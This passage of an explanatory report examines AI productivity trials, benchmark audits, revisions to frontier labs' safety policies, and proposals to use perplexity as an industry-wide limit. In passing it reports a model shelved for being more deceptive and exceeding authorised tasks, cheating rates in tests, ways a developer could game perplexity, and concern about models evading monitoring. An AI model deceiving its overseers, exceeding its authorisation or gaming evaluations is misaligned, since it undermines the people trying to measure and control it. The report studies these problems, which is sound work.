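Much of the loss occurred in the conversation, where people often left out symptoms the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients failed to predict these problems, so the clinic shouldn't assume that a phone agent that handles simulated calls well will do well with real patients. However, the participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully.

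### Experienced programmers with and without AI

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

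The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The researchers chose time per task because people can raise other measures without doing more work. For example, AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or programmers may split one change into several. Neither could affect this result much, because the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. The trial's main limit is that it studied experts working on large, mature projects with high standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

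METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The new estimates suggested a benefit, but the intervals around both included zero effect.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Same people, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New people, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

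METR considers the later trial unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without.

Randomisation can't correct for this, because it happens after people have chosen the tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and ten that each take two hours without AI but one hour with it. AI cuts the total time by 25%. If the programmer withholds five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured reduction will be only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

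Possible remedies have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding any, but the work would be less realistic. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would have a similar benefit, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for all their work.

Surveys are easier to run than trials but harder to trust. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

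### From more code to more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have become part of the product) per engineer per month. The study covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests.

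The company approached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active programmer had risen by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers used the staged roll-out method. They compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

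This gave an increase of about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Programmers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain. Two methods with stricter comparison groups estimated average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

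Output rose by only about 12% when programmers first adopted AI. Most of the estimated gain came later, as they used it more, so a shorter study would have found a smaller gain.

The programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. But the metric did not measure changes in code review. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became far more common.

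The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But problems such as hard-to-maintain code may take years to appear. The study therefore shows that the company completed more changes, but not how much those changes were worth.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI closer to the people who use software. They used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers who had adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. The number of code changes rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% when agents that work alongside the programmer were added, and by 180% with agents that work alone.

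The gains were much smaller in later stages. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives increases of 50% in projects and 30% in software releases. The researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, so it is probably fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% than with the 180%. App stores gained new apps, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, a standard economic formula gives

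output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort could not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows how a very large gain in one step can become a small gain at the end.

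New apps may also need time to find users, so flat usage in the first year or so doesn't prove that they are worthless. A company could measure the same stages in its own work, from code changes to releases to customer use, and assign more people to the stage where the gain disappears.

### Trials that end after the model has been replaced

A model may be out of date by the time better outcome data arrive. MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022, and its main results came out in January 2026. Developers have also replaced all the language models that Bean, Payne and colleagues tested.

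Trial results go out of date fastest when models improve quickly. A programmer from METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models already needed far less guidance. He thought people still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

A long study may also measure several models at once. Anthropic released three major models while He and colleagues were collecting data. AI users didn't clearly gain more than non-users after any of the releases. But by the last release, only 36 programmers were still working without AI, which was too few for a precise comparison.

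An old trial can still be useful if the part it tested hasn't changed. In the clinic, a new model changes who is on the list but not what staff say on the phone. If the trial shows that calls prevent 40% of misses among flagged patients, the engineers can run the new model without acting on its predictions, measure its precision, and multiply that by 40% to estimate the misses prevented per flagged patient. This works if the patients on the new list respond to calls as those on the old list did. It would fail if the old list consisted mostly of forgetful patients and the new one of people with unpredictable work shifts. For a diagnostic model, a hospital can instead calculate the best and worst outcomes that are compatible with its old trial.

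An organisation can also keep a small trial running permanently. The clinic could choose 5% of flagged patients at random, or 25 a month, and not phone them. After a year, it could compare these 300 patients with the 5,700 it had phoned, and estimate the effect of the calls to within about 6 percentage points. If the clinic changed its model during the year, it could compare results before and after the change, though less precisely.

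With the 25 patients, the clinic could also keep measuring the model's precision, which the calls would otherwise distort. There would be about five more missed appointments a month, 905 instead of 900. That falls just short of the goal, so the managers should allow for the increase when they set the target.

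## When criteria may be changed after they are set

The clinic's managers can reasonably raise the goal from 900 to 905 missed appointments when they start the permanent trial. If they raise it after a month ends with 904 misses, they are moving the goalposts, which means changing a criterion so that a disappointing result counts as a success. The new goal and the reason for it are the same in both cases, so readers of the final report can tell the cases apart only if someone recorded when the goal changed.

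### Four tests for a revision

Four questions help to tell a justified revision from a convenient one:

- Did anyone know the reason before the result, or could someone have established it without looking at the result?
- Does the team still report the result under the old criterion?
- Who approved the change, and did they stand to gain from it?
- Could the revision have gone against the people who proposed it?

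The last question is easy to overlook. Suppose the booking records show that 235 of the 500 patients the clinic's model flags miss their appointments. Precision is 47%, below the pass mark of 50%. The engineers suspect errors in the records, so they check the 265 patients marked as attended. They find 15 patients who arrived more than 15 minutes late, which the plan counts as a miss. Precision rises to 250/500, or 50%.

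Those corrections are all right, but the engineers checked only the records where finding an error would help them. If they had also checked the 235 recorded misses, they might have found 15 patients who came on time but whom a receptionist forgot to mark, which would bring precision back to 47%. A fair check would cover all 500 records and be done by someone who doesn't know the score.

A revision can fail one of these tests and still be correct. For example, people often discover a real fault only because a result looks strange. In that case, the clinic could report precision under both the old criterion and the new one, and apply the new one to next month's appointments before relying on it.

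### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in METR's patch-review study. OpenAI had published the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

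OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests require a function name that its description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

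Anyone can confirm a fault like this by reading the description and the tests, without knowing how any model scored. But the scores determined which problems the engineers examined. Because a model had often failed each of the 138 problems, the audit was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to the other 362 problems. METR had looked at patches that passed the tests, and found many that maintainers would reject.

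Even so, the audit gives a good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare the best models. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those without knowing the answers, a model that didn't know them could score at most 83.6%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Because contamination raises scores, this evidence counted against OpenAI's own results.

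OpenAI made the decision alone, although it competes with the companies whose scores it advised people to stop using. It also stopped reporting the old measure, but outsiders can still run the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists it with the label "Flawed".

OpenAI's next audit is better evidence that it was not just protecting its scores. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. This time, the audit also looked for tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

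The human reviewers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. But they reviewed only the 286 tasks that software had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. The software had chosen which tasks to flag partly by examining models' attempts.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes are little evidence of its ability, and the audit would have been just as necessary if OpenAI had liked the scores.

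### Capability thresholds and Anthropic's revised policy

Changing a criterion is more serious when the criterion determines whether a company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company developed such metrics partly for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

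These policies began as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. Safeguards take time and money, so the company gains if it concludes that its model is still below the capability threshold, which is the reverse of the incentive with a pass mark.

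Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, that commitment is no longer independent of what competitors do. Version 3.0 also separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the company's safety goals are now public targets instead of binding commitments, but it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

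Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
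- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards without help from governments or other developers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in its response, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

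A company also has less reason to work urgently on safeguards if it can relax its commitment when they prove too difficult. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says that creating this urgency was one of the original goals.

The revision's results on the four tests are mixed. Anthropic made the revision before its models reached the highest levels, and it still publishes the stricter measures as recommendations, so readers can compare them with what the company does. However, Anthropic's own board approves changes to the policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but no outside organisation can veto a change. The revision also removed an unconditional promise, which could only give Anthropic more freedom, although the new reporting rules add duties.

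Anthropic says it recognised from the beginning that one company acting alone would probably be unable to implement some later safeguards. It could have written an exception for this into the first version, so that people knew how far they could rely on the promise.

OpenAI added an exception of this kind in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The exception weakens the commitment, but readers know in advance when the company might depart from it.

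### Two thresholds that worked against the company

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, sets this threshold at double the normal rate of progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one, if AI's contribution is plausibly a large part of the reason. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement, not 18-fold.

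The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects this rate. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have waited. The wording was already in the July version, so the company did not choose it in response to the autumn's results.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. This supports Anthropic's decision, though the policy's threshold concerns overall capabilities, which include work that is harder to score.

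METR also said that Anthropic's Risk Report from August had understated the acceleration, which raises the question of whether the company could have declared the threshold met sooner. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers.

When a model meets the threshold, the policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers it and has significant redactions. The policy doesn't require an automatic pause, but it promises a delay in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security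 and alignment, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied its standards even though this meant shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

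In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That result is consistent with a real improvement, but we can't tell from the release alone whether the new model met the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 or OpenAI changed the standard. To rule out a changed standard, OpenAI would have to publish both models' results on the same tests, with the pass mark it used in September.

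### Reporting what would have changed the conclusion

Readers can judge such decisions more easily if the developer explains which results would have led to a different decision. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose including this explanation in reports on benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society.

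The standard asks developers to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also asks which findings would show the report's conclusion to be wrong, called falsification conditions, and whether the developer pre-registered them. For example, a company might register that a score below 30% on a test of laboratory problem-solving would rule out a capability and a score above 70% would rule it in. If the model then scored 65%, the company could not declare it safe by arguing that only scores above 70% had ever mattered.

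With a score of 65%, the company would be in the same position as Anthropic with its biology tests, because it couldn't show whether the risk was low or high. So a plan also needs a rule for scores in between. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. If a company registers this rule beforehand, it can't treat uncertainty as permission to continue.

To help readers spot late changes, developers should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, predict how well models will perform in the near future, and say how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Staff who had only two days, for example, would have had little chance to challenge a convenient interpretation.

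The standard judges how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A company could clearly report a weak test, or admit that it registered nothing. That admission would still be useful because readers would know to give the conclusion less weight.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Company policies use different thresholds, so they can't easily serve as a limit for the whole industry. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using one number for every developer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

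log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Log-perplexity is log loss applied to text, so lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He suggests limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

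Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader case for such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for good results. The table compares four OpenAI models, using scores reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*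 (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level could therefore have permitted most of the progress between those two models.

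In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could only roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be exactly the same for those companies, particularly if they moved more of their effort into later training.

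Kaplan expects a limit meant to make development safer to push companies towards reinforcement learning. He considers this a drawback in its own right, because he argues that reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The remaining drawback is that companies could manipulate the number. A proper score such as log loss rewards accurate probabilities, but a company facing a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to tokens containing Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would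 notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Even honest companies would need to agree on how to calculate the number. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 910. One company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.70. The other company's software splits it into 1,600 tokens, which gives 0.57, so only its model would seem to have fallen below a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the problem, and OpenAI employees replied that this kind of adjustment would not be hard.

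Kaplan proposes tracking pretraining loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions pass the most important tests for a revision. He suggested them before anyone had set a limit, and he would keep the original measure. The last one also counts against his own company, Anthropic, which had already declared that its threshold for accelerated research had been met.

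But the new measures, though closer to what people fear, are harder to define and measure, as Anthropic found with its biology thresholds. Perplexity was supposed to avoid this problem. It is precise but leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. If developers must stop when any one measure reaches its limit, a company can't keep going by manipulating perplexity alone, but it can still dispute whether it has reached one of the vaguer limits.

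Larsen and colleagues would accept an imperfect limit on perplexity and improve it over time, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. They think such a limit would slow progress somewhat and set a standard that developers could extend. The rules for amending the limit are therefore as important as the initial limit. Developers could agree at the start that an outside body must approve any change, and that every company will keep publishing its results under the old limit.
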